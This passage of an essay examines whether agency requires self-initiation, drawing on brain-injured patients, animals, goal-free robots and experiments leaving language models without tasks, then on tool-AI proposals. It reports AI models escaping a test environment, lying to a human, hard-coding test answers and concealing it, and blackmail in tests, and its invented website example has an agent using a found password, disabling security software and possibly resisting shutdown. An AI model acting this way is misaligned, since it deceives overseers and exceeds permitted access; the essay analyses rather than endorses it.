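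In *E. coli*, initiative and goal pursuit are also hard to separate. The cell cannot turn toward food, and it makes progress only because its runs between tumbles last longer when conditions are improving. Without spontaneous tumbles, it could not steer. So at least one organism needs spontaneous behavior to pursue a goal, but for a mechanical reason that does not apply to an animal that can see or smell which way to go and turn that way.

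The stung cockroach is hard to classify because it starts fewer actions on its own and also does less to stay alive when prompted. If it seems less of an agent than an ordinary cockroach, either loss could be the reason.

### A capacity for initiative that goes unused

The clerk is a weak counterexample, since she presumably goes home and cooks dinner without anyone asking. A defender of self-initiation can therefore make the weaker claim that an agent needs the capacity to start things but need not use it, just as a good swimmer who stays on the beach all summer is still a swimmer.

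This claim is more plausible but harder to test. An afternoon of answering requests would look the same whether or not the clerk could do anything else. To find out, someone would have to watch her when she has no requests to answer, or examine whatever in her starts actions.

Patients with auto-activation deficit are a better test, because they do nothing for hours when left alone. The defender might say that the injury hides their capacity without removing it, which philosophers call masking. A glass in thick padding is still fragile, although it will not break if someone drops it. The stung cockroach is a good example of masking, since it walks normally again within about a week.

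The comparison with a padded glass may fit some patients too. LD, the kitchen aide, regained much of his initiative within three years, and his compulsions suggest that he may never have lost all of it. But padding leaves the glass unchanged, whereas lack of oxygen had destroyed parts of LD's brain. During the first months, he was arguably more like a glass that had been melted down and might be recast. If a capacity that must first be rebuilt counts as one the patient already has, almost any living person will meet the requirement.

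A different defense is that LD belonged to a kind of creature that normally initiates actions. This lets him count as an agent but gives up the original idea, because his agency would then depend on what other people can do. We would learn nothing about LD himself by finding out that he was an agent.

The remaining option is to deny that LD was an agent until his initiative returned. At 15 months, he solved visual puzzles about as well as healthy people do, which required him to compare patterns, reject wrong answers and settle on one. If he was not an agent, these were not things he did, and it is hard to say what else they could have been. He also differed from the kitten in *Defining Agency*, which benefits when its mother warms it, because he produced the answers himself.

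An imaginary case, adapted from another of Frankfurt's arguments, avoids the complications of brain damage. In the original, published in 1969, a man named Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

Suppose a device in a woman's brain would block any attempt to start something unprompted but would affect nothing else. She spends an afternoon answering a friend's questions and never tries to start anything unprompted, so the device does nothing. Her answers are exactly what they would have been without it, so switching it on can hardly have stopped her from being an agent.

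Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two ideas are incompatible, because guidance requires being able to intervene in the movement, and Black's presence takes that ability away from Jones. The objection does not apply to the woman, because the device leaves her free to correct an answer or break it off. Her ability to correct the answer helps make it hers, but her ability to get up and water the plants does not seem to.

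These cases do not strictly refute the claim about capacity, because no patient described here had lost all initiative and the imaginary case rests on intuition. But they make it hard to explain why the capacity should affect whether a prompted action counts as an action. The capacity clearly matters in other ways, since a person who never starts anything depends on others to notice when he needs food or a doctor. Mitchell thinks it unhelpful to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, and his view suits these cases. LD may still have been an agent, but with agency over much less of his life than before.

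### Whether agency is more than plasticity

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, questions whether "agency" picks out something real in animals and cells, as the discussion so far has assumed. He told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be only "a fancy synonym" for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently as circumstances change. Biologists have always known that organisms are plastic. He also thinks it is important to distinguish an organism that is an agent from one that merely behaves as if it were.

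In a 2025 critique, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". Saying that an organism did something "because of its agency" is circular if agency is just the capacity to do such things. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticized, replied that she means nothing mysterious by the term and that her claims can be tested. With Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, she had defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own maintenance by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. Their definition does not include initiative, so an organism that only responded to its conditions could satisfy it.

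Okasha's doubt has some force against a definition this broad. A plant that grows larger leaves in the shade would satisfy the definition, but "plasticity" describes the plant equally well. A plastic organism changes what it does when conditions change, whereas one pursuing a goal also varies its behavior under the same conditions until it gets a particular result. Jennings's sea anemone tried one way of removing debris after another and stopped when the debris was gone. Researchers can test for that pattern whether or not they call it agency.

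Biologists can find out which organisms start acting unprompted, which ones persist toward a result, and whether one ability survives the loss of the other. If Okasha is right that the word "agent" adds nothing to such descriptions, biology cannot settle whether agency requires self-initiation. Reserving the word for systems with both abilities would not show that a system with only one of them lacks whatever the other makes possible.

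DiFrisco offers a stricter test. He considers the claim that organisms devise their own goals untestable, except in subjects that can report their mental states. LD could report his mental states, and he said his mind was completely empty. If he was pursuing a goal when he solved the puzzles, an examiner had probably just given it to him.

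## Experiments on machines left without a task

Several research groups have left machines running without a task and recorded what the machines did. As with the flies in the blank drum, an input that the experimenters failed to remove may explain the behavior. That input is often easy to find in machines because a person wrote it.

### Robots with no goal to reach

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, simulated robots that explored their own movements without a goal and without random numbers to vary what they did. A small neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into motor commands. At every step, a fixed rule adjusted the network to increase the predictive information of the readings, which is how much past readings reveal about future ones. The simplest version compares each reading with the next:

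predictive information = H(next) − H(next | current)

H(next) is the uncertainty about the next reading, measured in bits, and H(next | current) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the current one. Suppose a sensor reports which of four positions an arm is in. If the arm never moves, both terms are 0, and so is their difference. If it jumps to a random position each time, knowing the current position doesn't help predict the next, so the difference is 2 − 2 = 0. If it sweeps through the four positions in a fixed order, the readings vary just as much, but each one determines the next, so the difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The rule therefore favors movement that is varied but predictable.

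The usual calculation averages over a long record and assumes that the robot keeps behaving the same way. Martius and colleagues wanted behavior that kept changing, so they used a short sliding window instead. The rule mainly amplifies small fluctuations in the loop from sensors to motors and back, which destabilizes the robot's current way of moving. New movements produce new sensor readings, the rule adjusts the network again, and the robot never settles into a final behavior.

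A simulated humanoid produced a series of coordinated movement patterns that depended on its body and surroundings. In another simulation, physically linked parts with separate controllers began to work together without central control. Martius and colleagues suggest that variability in animals might arise from a similar process, one that follows fixed rules but looks "indecipherable" to an observer.

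The simulations show that this is possible, much as the logistic map did for the timing of a fly's turns, but not that it happens in animals. The robots also ran in a closed loop. Their designers gave them no place to reach or object to find, but did choose the quantity that the rule increased.

### Language models in a repeating cycle

A language model does nothing between calls, so it needs more help to keep going. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) used a program that called models in repeated cycles. At the end of each cycle the model wrote a note to itself, and the program immediately called it again with that note and the record of earlier cycles. The model could store text in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who could answer but could not start a conversation. Engineers call a language model that works through such a program an agent, which leaves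 open whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

Szeider tested six models from four companies, running each three times for ten cycles, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model built something over several cycles. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, moved on to a route-finding algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad paths, and ended by finding four bugs in its own code. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, began it instead by reading its stored notes about itself, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery. In the other seven runs, the model mostly reflected philosophically on its own nature. In one, Claude Opus compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

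| Model | Building projects | Experimenting on itself | Philosophical reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each model had only three runs, but the differences between models are probably real. If every model were equally likely to produce each of the three patterns, a given model would repeat one pattern in all its runs one time in nine, and three or more of the six models would do so only about 2 percent of the time. The sorting of runs into patterns is less certain, because Szeider drew the patterns from the same runs and counted Grok's emotion simulator as a project while noting its "philosophical undertones".

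The models' descriptions of themselves are poor evidence of anything inside them. Szeider had all six models continue each run's record and rate their own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a human's). Ratings for the same record could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model.

The models had received a good deal of direction, although Szeider calls their behavior spontaneous. The instructions at the start of every cycle described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The operator's replies also gave direction. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it, and Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic. Such instructions can explain why a model was active, but not why o3 took up ants as a subject.

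### One prompt, with and without random numbers

Some of the variation between runs may come from a random number generator. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the program takes the token with the highest score.

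Suppose the prompt is "Think of a food" and the model considers only three answers.

| Answer | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | At 0.2 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Pizza | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Haggis | 0 | 9.0% | under 0.01% | 0 |

At temperature 1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives apple, one from 0.665 to 0.910 gives pizza, and anything higher gives haggis. Three runs of the same prompt that draw 0.31, 0.72 and 0.95 give apple, pizza and haggis. At temperature 0, all three give apple. The model computes the same scores in every run, so the differences at temperature 1 come entirely from the draw.

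Even the draw is usually repeatable, because the generator calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed would give apple, pizza and haggis again. The program resembles the doorbell with the drum of twelve tunes in this way.

Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which make most token choices nearly certain. But a long text includes some near ties. If the scores of two tokens differ by only 0.1, a model at temperature 0.2 still picks the lower-scoring one 38 percent of the time, and after one different token it is continuing a different text. Grok is harder to explain, because it ran at temperature 0 but was the only model to show all three patterns. Tiny rounding differences between computations may have changed the outcome of a near tie. Once Grok's messages to the operator differed, the replies would have differed too. Sampling may therefore not account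 for all the variation between runs, but the rest could have come from rounding and the operator's replies rather than from the model.

Training is a more likely explanation than sampling for consistent differences between models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, using open prompts much like the one above. The chat versions concentrated on far fewer topics, so training had removed much of the variety before any sampling took place.

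In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to remove almost all instructions. They gave 16 models openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, left out the formatting that marks text as a conversation, and collected 256,000 texts at temperature 1. More than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics. Meta's Llama models most often wrote literature. Religious texts made up 4.6 percent of the output from DeepSeek's models, compared with less than 0.05 percent for GPT-OSS. Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, probably because their training data contained many of them.

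When Kwon and Zou put the conversational formatting back, models often just asked what the user wanted. A model's behavior with "no prompt" thus depends heavily on which parts of the prompt remain.

### A folder where nothing happens

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, came closest to the blank drum. They gave ten models a folder of files, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. Nothing in the folder changed unless the model changed it, so no new event could trigger an action. They prompted the model with "Do what you want," told it that it had no assigned task, or invited it to explore and decide what to do. They ran 1,800 such trials of up to 50 turns each.

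In 80.3 percent of the runs without a task, the model wrote no file before it reached the limit, though it had nearly always read some of the records. Only 18.7 percent of the runs produced a file or a task of the model's own, compared with 86.0 percent when the prompt asked for a short summary. Across the whole study, the model spent more than a quarter of its turns rereading files.

The models differed greatly here too. Google's Gemma produced nothing in any open-ended run. The Swiss model Apertus produced something in 90 percent of its runs, although most of its files contained nothing specific. All the models ran at the same temperature, so random sampling cannot account for the gap.

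Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In each of its three runs in Szeider's study, it filled ten cycles with self-study or philosophy. In the study with the files, it produced something in only 32.2 percent of its open-ended runs. The set-ups differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but an obvious candidate is that only Szeider's instructions told the model to be proactive.

The low figures may also understate what models would do in ordinary use, because the models tested could not ask anyone a question. In 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, their reasoning included a statement that they needed an instruction. Still, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also reports limited exploration by open-source models, even though they were prompted to explore freely and gather information.

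### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected 13 copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to simulated bodies and left each on its own island for 30 hours. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The copies built towers, arranged cubes into pictures, tried bowling and tested the islands' physics. They began in identical conditions but developed different habits. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours and never stepped onto a raised platform.

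Some of this activity was useful later. Six copies discovered that a cube flies higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the designers had not known. When the researchers then assigned the task of getting objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced copies placed an average of 10.3 objects there, compared with 3.5 for new copies.

The initial instructions described the model as naturally curious and easily bored, but this description was neither necessary for varied activity nor enough to produce it. When Cloos and colleagues removed the description and shortened the instructions in five further runs, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received the full description and did much less.

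The automatic messages probably mattered more. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and the program then sent a message telling it not to stop and to continue doing whatever it wanted. The program also started a new session every hour, because otherwise the model became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers kept both measures when they removed the description.

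### What the equivalent of the fly controls would be

These automatic messages resemble the wind in Wilson's locust experiment, which started the wingbeats but did not time them. A message to continue contains nothing about towers or bowling, so it explains much of why there was any activity but not what the activity was about. The flies in the blank drum, by contrast, kept turning for half an hour without a prompt to continue.

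An open loop would require the program to give the model the same text at every call, whatever the model had written before. Kwon and Zou in effect did this, since they started each text afresh from its opening. With this design, a model cannot be merely reacting to its own earlier output, but it also cannot pursue a project over several cycles, because it has no record of the project.

The effects of sampling and instructions should be easier to measure in a machine than in an animal. Researchers can't return a fly to an earlier state and run it again, but they can restart a model from identical text and change only the seed or one phrase of the instructions. When Kozachek and Srivastava tried other wordings, the rates for individual models changed, so any single figure for how active a model is "by itself" depends partly on the phrasing.

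Experiments on machines also need a control that experiments on flies do not, because a machine may infer that it is being tested. In early runs on the island, some agents inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. A model whose training data includes descriptions of such experiments may behave as those descriptions would lead a reader to expect.

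Timing is the most direct evidence of self-initiation, and in most of these studies the program controlled it. A better test would send the model an identical, contentless signal at regular intervals and record when it acts. Something similar happened in the island runs, where some copies, between activities, replied with only a dot to several messages telling them to continue. The message was the same each time, so it cannot explain why a copy rested after one and acted after another. But the conversation had grown longer in the meantime, random sampling may have produced a different result, and an hourly restart may have ended some of the pauses. Researchers would have to compare the timing with what these sources of variation would produce, as Maye and colleagues compared a fly's turns with noise.

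### Unrequested action in late 2026

Machines that act without a specific request are now consumer products. OpenAI launched assistants called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to more subscribers in December, in competition with Meta's assistant Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot runs on its own cloud computer and can keep working after the user leaves, but it asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

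*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, which states that a Dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the user's connected apps. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his Dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot checks the store's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, starts a refund request.

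The user asked for neither action, but the lower price clearly triggers the refund request, just as seeing an object prompted Lhermitte's patients to use it.

A timer can also start an episode. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a system that receives an automatic message when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The system then selects maintenance tasks and carries them out overnight, within limits that people set beforehand. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) studies an agent that proposes its own tasks, but Cloos and colleagues point out that proposing a task was a stage built into the program.

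Researchers have also reported agents doing things that nobody intended or asked for. Before Cloos and colleagues isolated their agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code that defined the island, and some found other copies' runs and began interacting with them. These actions still took place partway through episodes that the experimenters' program had started.

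## Does a system that only answers lack agency?

A program started every episode on the islands. Whether this counts against the agents there depends on whether an agent has to start the whole episode or only its own actions during it. Two arguments about systems that only respond sound alike but rely on different facts. Some philosophers deny that language models are agents because the models only react, and some AI researchers hope to make AI safe by building systems that only answer.

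### Language models as reactive systems

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "fundamentally reactive". A model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) stay fixed after training, so responding to a prompt leaves no trace in the model. The two authors compare this process to an object that is pushed and then rolls downhill along a fixed, though probabilistic, path. By their standard, an agent must have its own identity and norms and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Reactivity counts against the model only on the last of these conditions.

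Even there, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model fails only partly. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Engineers extend this loop by giving the model a memory, tools, instructions to plan and check its work, or other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such a system can partly escape its downhill path "by rewriting the landscape". They compare a bare model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to keep pursuing a goal. The comparison supports the case for agency, because Leonard with his notes is plainly an agent, and the systems people now use often have an equivalent of those notes.

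They conclude that even the extended systems are not agents, mainly on grounds of identity and norms. People build and maintain a language model and set its standards of success through training, whereas a bacterium makes its own membrane and dies if it cannot feed itself. This may be a good reason to deny that language models are agents, but it does not depend on their being reactive, because a model that ran continuously without anyone calling it would fail to qualify for the same reasons.

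In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also call language models fundamentally reactive. They mean that the models cannot learn from events as they happen or go beyond their training, and that designers fix their objectives in advance. They define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. This definition does not require a system to start anything unprompted.

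Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, come closer to requiring initiative. For them, an agent is something that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. It is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores or how. A machine may, however, decide how to act without deciding whether to act. For example, an assistant that has to do the shopping may still pick the shop and find a substitute for a missing ingredient. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language models are not yet agents, but they think that adding a record of the system's own past and the ability to plan experiments might make one.

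### Speech without a stimulus

*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (Carchidi, 2026) contrasts language models with ordinary human speech. In 1637 Descartes proposed a test for telling a person from a machine built to look like one. He thought the machine might utter words when something acted on its body, but could not arrange them in enough ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said, as even the dullest person can. The linguist Noam Chomsky later described human speech as unlimited in range and not controlled by any identifiable stimulus, yet appropriate to the situation.

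Carchidi calls speech of this kind creative and distinguishes it from productivity, which is only the ability to generate new structures from a system of rules. On this view, language models are very productive but not creative. In Chomsky's terms, a machine may be "impelled" to act but cannot be "inclined" to. For example, an OpenAI model produced a new proof that disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it did so because someone had given it an input.

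Carchidi extends this claim to systems that carry out long tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starts work when a user gives it a prompt and stops once it has checked the results, unless the user adds something. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days of its opening in January 2026. Some agents discussed a religion they had invented. But people had registered the agents and told them what to post about, and a "heartbeat" function regularly prompted them to take part.

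Chomsky's account of speech grew partly out of a dispute with Skinner, who argued in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) that stimuli control what people say. In a 1959 review, Chomsky imagined someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner could say that some subtle property of the painting controlled the remark, but if the person had said that the painting was hanging too low, he could have named a different property. He could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so he couldn't use it to predict what the person would say. Chomsky complained that the word "stimulus" had "lost all objectivity" and that stimuli had been "driven back into the organism".

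Carchidi thinks people are not now stretching the word "prompt" in the same way, because anyone can identify the prompt before the model responds, and without a prompt there is no response. This is right about when a model runs, but less clearly right about what it produces. "What is 7 times 8?" almost completely determines the answer, while "Do what you want" determines very little. On the islands, the same message to continue preceded towers in some cases and bowling in others. Someone who says that the message controlled the tower is explaining it as Skinner would have explained "Dutch".

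Someone who holds that a model only answers could count its whole input as the prompt, including files and the results of earlier steps. The output then follows from the input and the model's parameters, apart from random sampling and rounding. Researchers can check this by running the model again, which Skinner could never do with a speaker. But after several hours of work, the model has written much of that input itself. Calling this text a stimulus puts the stimulus back inside the system, which was Chomsky's objection to Skinner's account. The remaining claim is that the same internal state and the same stimulus give the same reaction, which Jennings thought was true of *Stentor*, dogs and people alike.

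The contrast also assumes that human speech has no identifiable stimulus, which depends partly on how little anyone can record. A program can log every character that reaches a model, but nobody has such a record for a person, so failing to find what prompted a remark is weak evidence that nothing did. Carchidi answers that hidden causes, however complicated, would not explain why people's remarks suit the situation, but also accepts that science may eventually explain ordinary speech. If so, "stimulus-free" may describe the limits of our current knowledge and not a permanent difference between people and machines.

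Descartes's test is also too weak for Carchidi's argument. A machine passes if it replies sensibly to what people say, so a system that only answers could pass. Carchidi has to add that a person could have said something else, or nothing, while a model has no ability to choose otherwise. But a model can refuse a request, and some of the copies on the islands answered messages with only a dot. Whether either counts as a choice is a question about free will, and knowing that a reply was prompted doesn't settle it for models or for people.

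Researchers who test whether models will scheme or resort to blackmail have described those that do as misaligned, meaning that the models' aims conflict with their users' aims. Carchidi prefers to say that such a model malfunctions, because the test determines its behavior. But a model that blackmails people whenever its situation resembles the test is dangerous under either description.

### Tools that calculate and agents that carry out

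The best-known case for tool AI, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), does not depend on stimuli. Karnofsky criticized a research group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that any highly capable AI would be an agent. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

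Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one between two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then displays that action and explains its likely effects, while the agent carries it out.

Suppose a traveler starts two programs, a tool and an agent, to get to Boston by noon as cheaply as possible, and both find that the 8:15 bus is cheapest. The tool shows the traveler this result, and the agent buys a ticket. If the tool instead ran by itself every morning and displayed the day's cheapest bus, it would still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition. His argument relies on a person deciding what to do with the result, and on the program having no overarching "want" that would give it a reason to deceive that person.

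Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, raised several objections. One pointed out that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, and another that people will want to do so because agents are faster. A third imagined a program that offers the user "press Enter for achieving peace". The user presses Enter, and only crickets are left. A user's approval gives little protection if the user does not understand what the action will do.

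Karnofsky quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, who argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example which information to acquire. If so, the pursuit of goals could begin during the calculation, before the program displays anything. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not address his idea of a tool or the comparison with existing software. Others had worried that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, displays a suggestion for collecting it.

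He also thought that almost all software could run as a tool. That was reasonable in 2012, but assistants such as OpenAI's Dots now take many actions without waiting for approval.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a more detailed design called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning things it can do in the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only give probabilities.

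They define a goal as a preference for one outcome in the world over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but the further training that makes it follow instructions typically gives it some.

Several features of the design are meant to keep goals out. During training, the system would adjust only its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so nothing would reward it for influencing events. Each question should also have only one correct answer, which would leave the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. The probability of an answer Y, given a question that assumes X, is

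P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If it rains on 20 percent of days, and it both rains and the trains run late on 15 percent of days, the probability of late trains given rain is 0.15/0.20, or 75 percent. But if a question assumes something to which the system assigns probability zero, the same division gives 0/0. Any answer is then consistent with the formula, and a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives.

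Forecasts that influence events create a similar problem. A prediction that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank, while a prediction that it is sound may keep depositors calm, so either could come true because it was made. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world.

Scientist AI would run only in response to a question and would remember nothing from one question to the next. These restrictions are meant to stop the system from building up goals or an awareness of its own situation, although the design looks like an application of the argument from reactivity. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could defeat these restrictions by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and adding the result to the next question. They say this would turn the system into an agent, even though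 it would still only be answering questions.

| Position | What it relies on | Does it matter who starts the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | A model does not maintain itself or create its own norms, and is only partly the source of its exchanges | Partly |
| Formosa and colleagues | Designers fix a model's objectives, and it does not learn as it goes | No |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | What a machine does is not up to the machine | Partly |
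| Carchidi | A model's output remains tied to identifiable input | Yes |
| Karnofsky | A person decides whether to act on the result, and the program wants nothing | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | The system has no goals and can do very little | Only as one safeguard |

### Starting an episode and pursuing a goal

If having input made a system reactive, no animal would be an agent, since even the flies in the blank drum could feel their own wings. An animal does stay active without a trigger, whereas a model does nothing between calls. Someone could argue that this makes models merely reactive, but it is hard to see why it should affect what the system is while it is running. When a tardigrade, a tiny animal, dries out, its metabolism almost stops, sometimes for years, until water revives it. The water restarts everything the animal does, but a revived tardigrade looking for food is just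 as much an agent as one that never dried out.

Whether a system starts an episode itself is separate from what it pursues during it. Patients who act only when asked can still work toward a solution once they have begun. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that can start itself from time to time to check for dust, but they rate its agency as fairly low. By contrast, their driverless taxi waits for a passenger to name a destination, then works out how to get there and makes split-second decisions to avoid accidents. They observe that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, while the systems form their own subgoals and plans.

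*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition does not require an agent to initiate behavior. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

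pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips, and *p* falls to 0.25, choosing right gives 0.30 and left gives 0.70. A mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will switch to the left. This sensitivity to the effects of its actions makes it an agent, even though somebody else puts it in the middle square to begin each trial.

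The definition can also count against calling an AI system an agent. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the behavior it produces is generally frozen afterward, so the trained system by itself is generally not an agent.

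Language models complicate this last point. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different effects. The same is true of a language model. If someone tells it that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, and it stops using the command, it has adapted during the episode although its parameters have not changed. One could object that its training had already fixed how it would respond to being told this. But the definition can still distinguish the language model from Scientist AI, even though both wait for a call. Scientist AI, asked what would happen if its answer had no influence, should give the same answer whatever effects that answer really has.

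In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the bolder claim that language models are "already taking initiative". In one of their examples, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a test that was not working. In another, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines, and told the person it had a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made programs pass their tests by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests, and users reported that it hid what it had done.

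All of these incidents happened after somebody had given the model a task, so they are not examples of self-initiation. In the puzzle incident, the testers had also prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud. Still, the models chose methods that nobody had specified, and Claude chose methods that its developers did not want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more of this because longer tasks leave more for the system to decide. They also argue that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, but a few incidents support that general trend much less than they support the claim that such behavior occurs.

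### One request and what follows

An invented example shows how much a single request can leave undecided. The owner of a small company asks an AI system to make the company's home page load in under two seconds. The system can edit the website, run programs and test the results. It measures a loading time of 6.1 seconds and starts working.

| What the system finds | What it does | Loading time afterward |
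|---|---|---|
| The images are much larger than necessary | Compresses them | 3.6 seconds |
| A database search is slow, and the system lacks permission to change it | Finds a password in an old file and uses it to change the search | 2.2 seconds |
| A security program records everything that happens on the site | Switches it off | 1.8 seconds |

The owner's request explains why the system worked on the home page and why it stopped at 1.8 seconds, but it doesn't mention images, passwords or security. The system adopted subgoals involving these because of what it found, and on a website with small images and a slow server it would have adopted others. If compressing the images had made the page slower, the system would have restored the originals. Jennings saw the same kind of persistence in the sea anemone.

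This work may have taken 200 calls to the model. The owner made the first, and a program made the other 199, each time including the record of what the model had done so far. The system started the search for a password, so it would be misleading to say that it started nothing, even though the model ran each time only because something called it.

The argument that models are not agents because they only respond has two premises. The first is that an agent starts at least some of its actions, and the second is that a model starts nothing. But "start" can mean two things here. If a step within an episode can count as an action, the system in the example does start some of its actions. If only starting a whole episode counts, a patient who acts only when asked is not an agent, even while solving a puzzle. The conclusion seems to follow only if the first premise is about actions and the second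 is about episodes.

The subgoals served the owner's goal, but that does not make them the owner's. The owner would probably have refused if the system had asked to switch off the security program. A system given a goal can therefore work toward something nobody approved. It could also resist being switched off for the same reason. If an administrator planned to stop the job before the page was fast enough, preventing this would help satisfy the request. The example does not show that real systems would do so, only that waiting for a request does not rule it out.

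Given the same request, Karnofsky's tool would instead have displayed a list of changes with the time each would save, and the owner could have accepted the smaller images and rejected the rest. Neither system starts until the owner asks, so the extra safety comes entirely from the owner's chance to review the plan before anything changes.

### What waiting for a call does limit

A model does nothing until someone calls it. Between calls, it cannot look for something to do, notice that the security staff have gone home, or spend the night improving a plan. If people become suspicious of it, they can stop calling it, and it cannot resist while it is not running. These are large safety advantages, whether or not the system is an agent when it runs.

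A model that only answers also can't choose when it acts. If an opportunity to do harm lasts ten minutes and nobody calls the model during that time, the model can't use it. Each episode starts with a call, so investigators can find out who or what made it.

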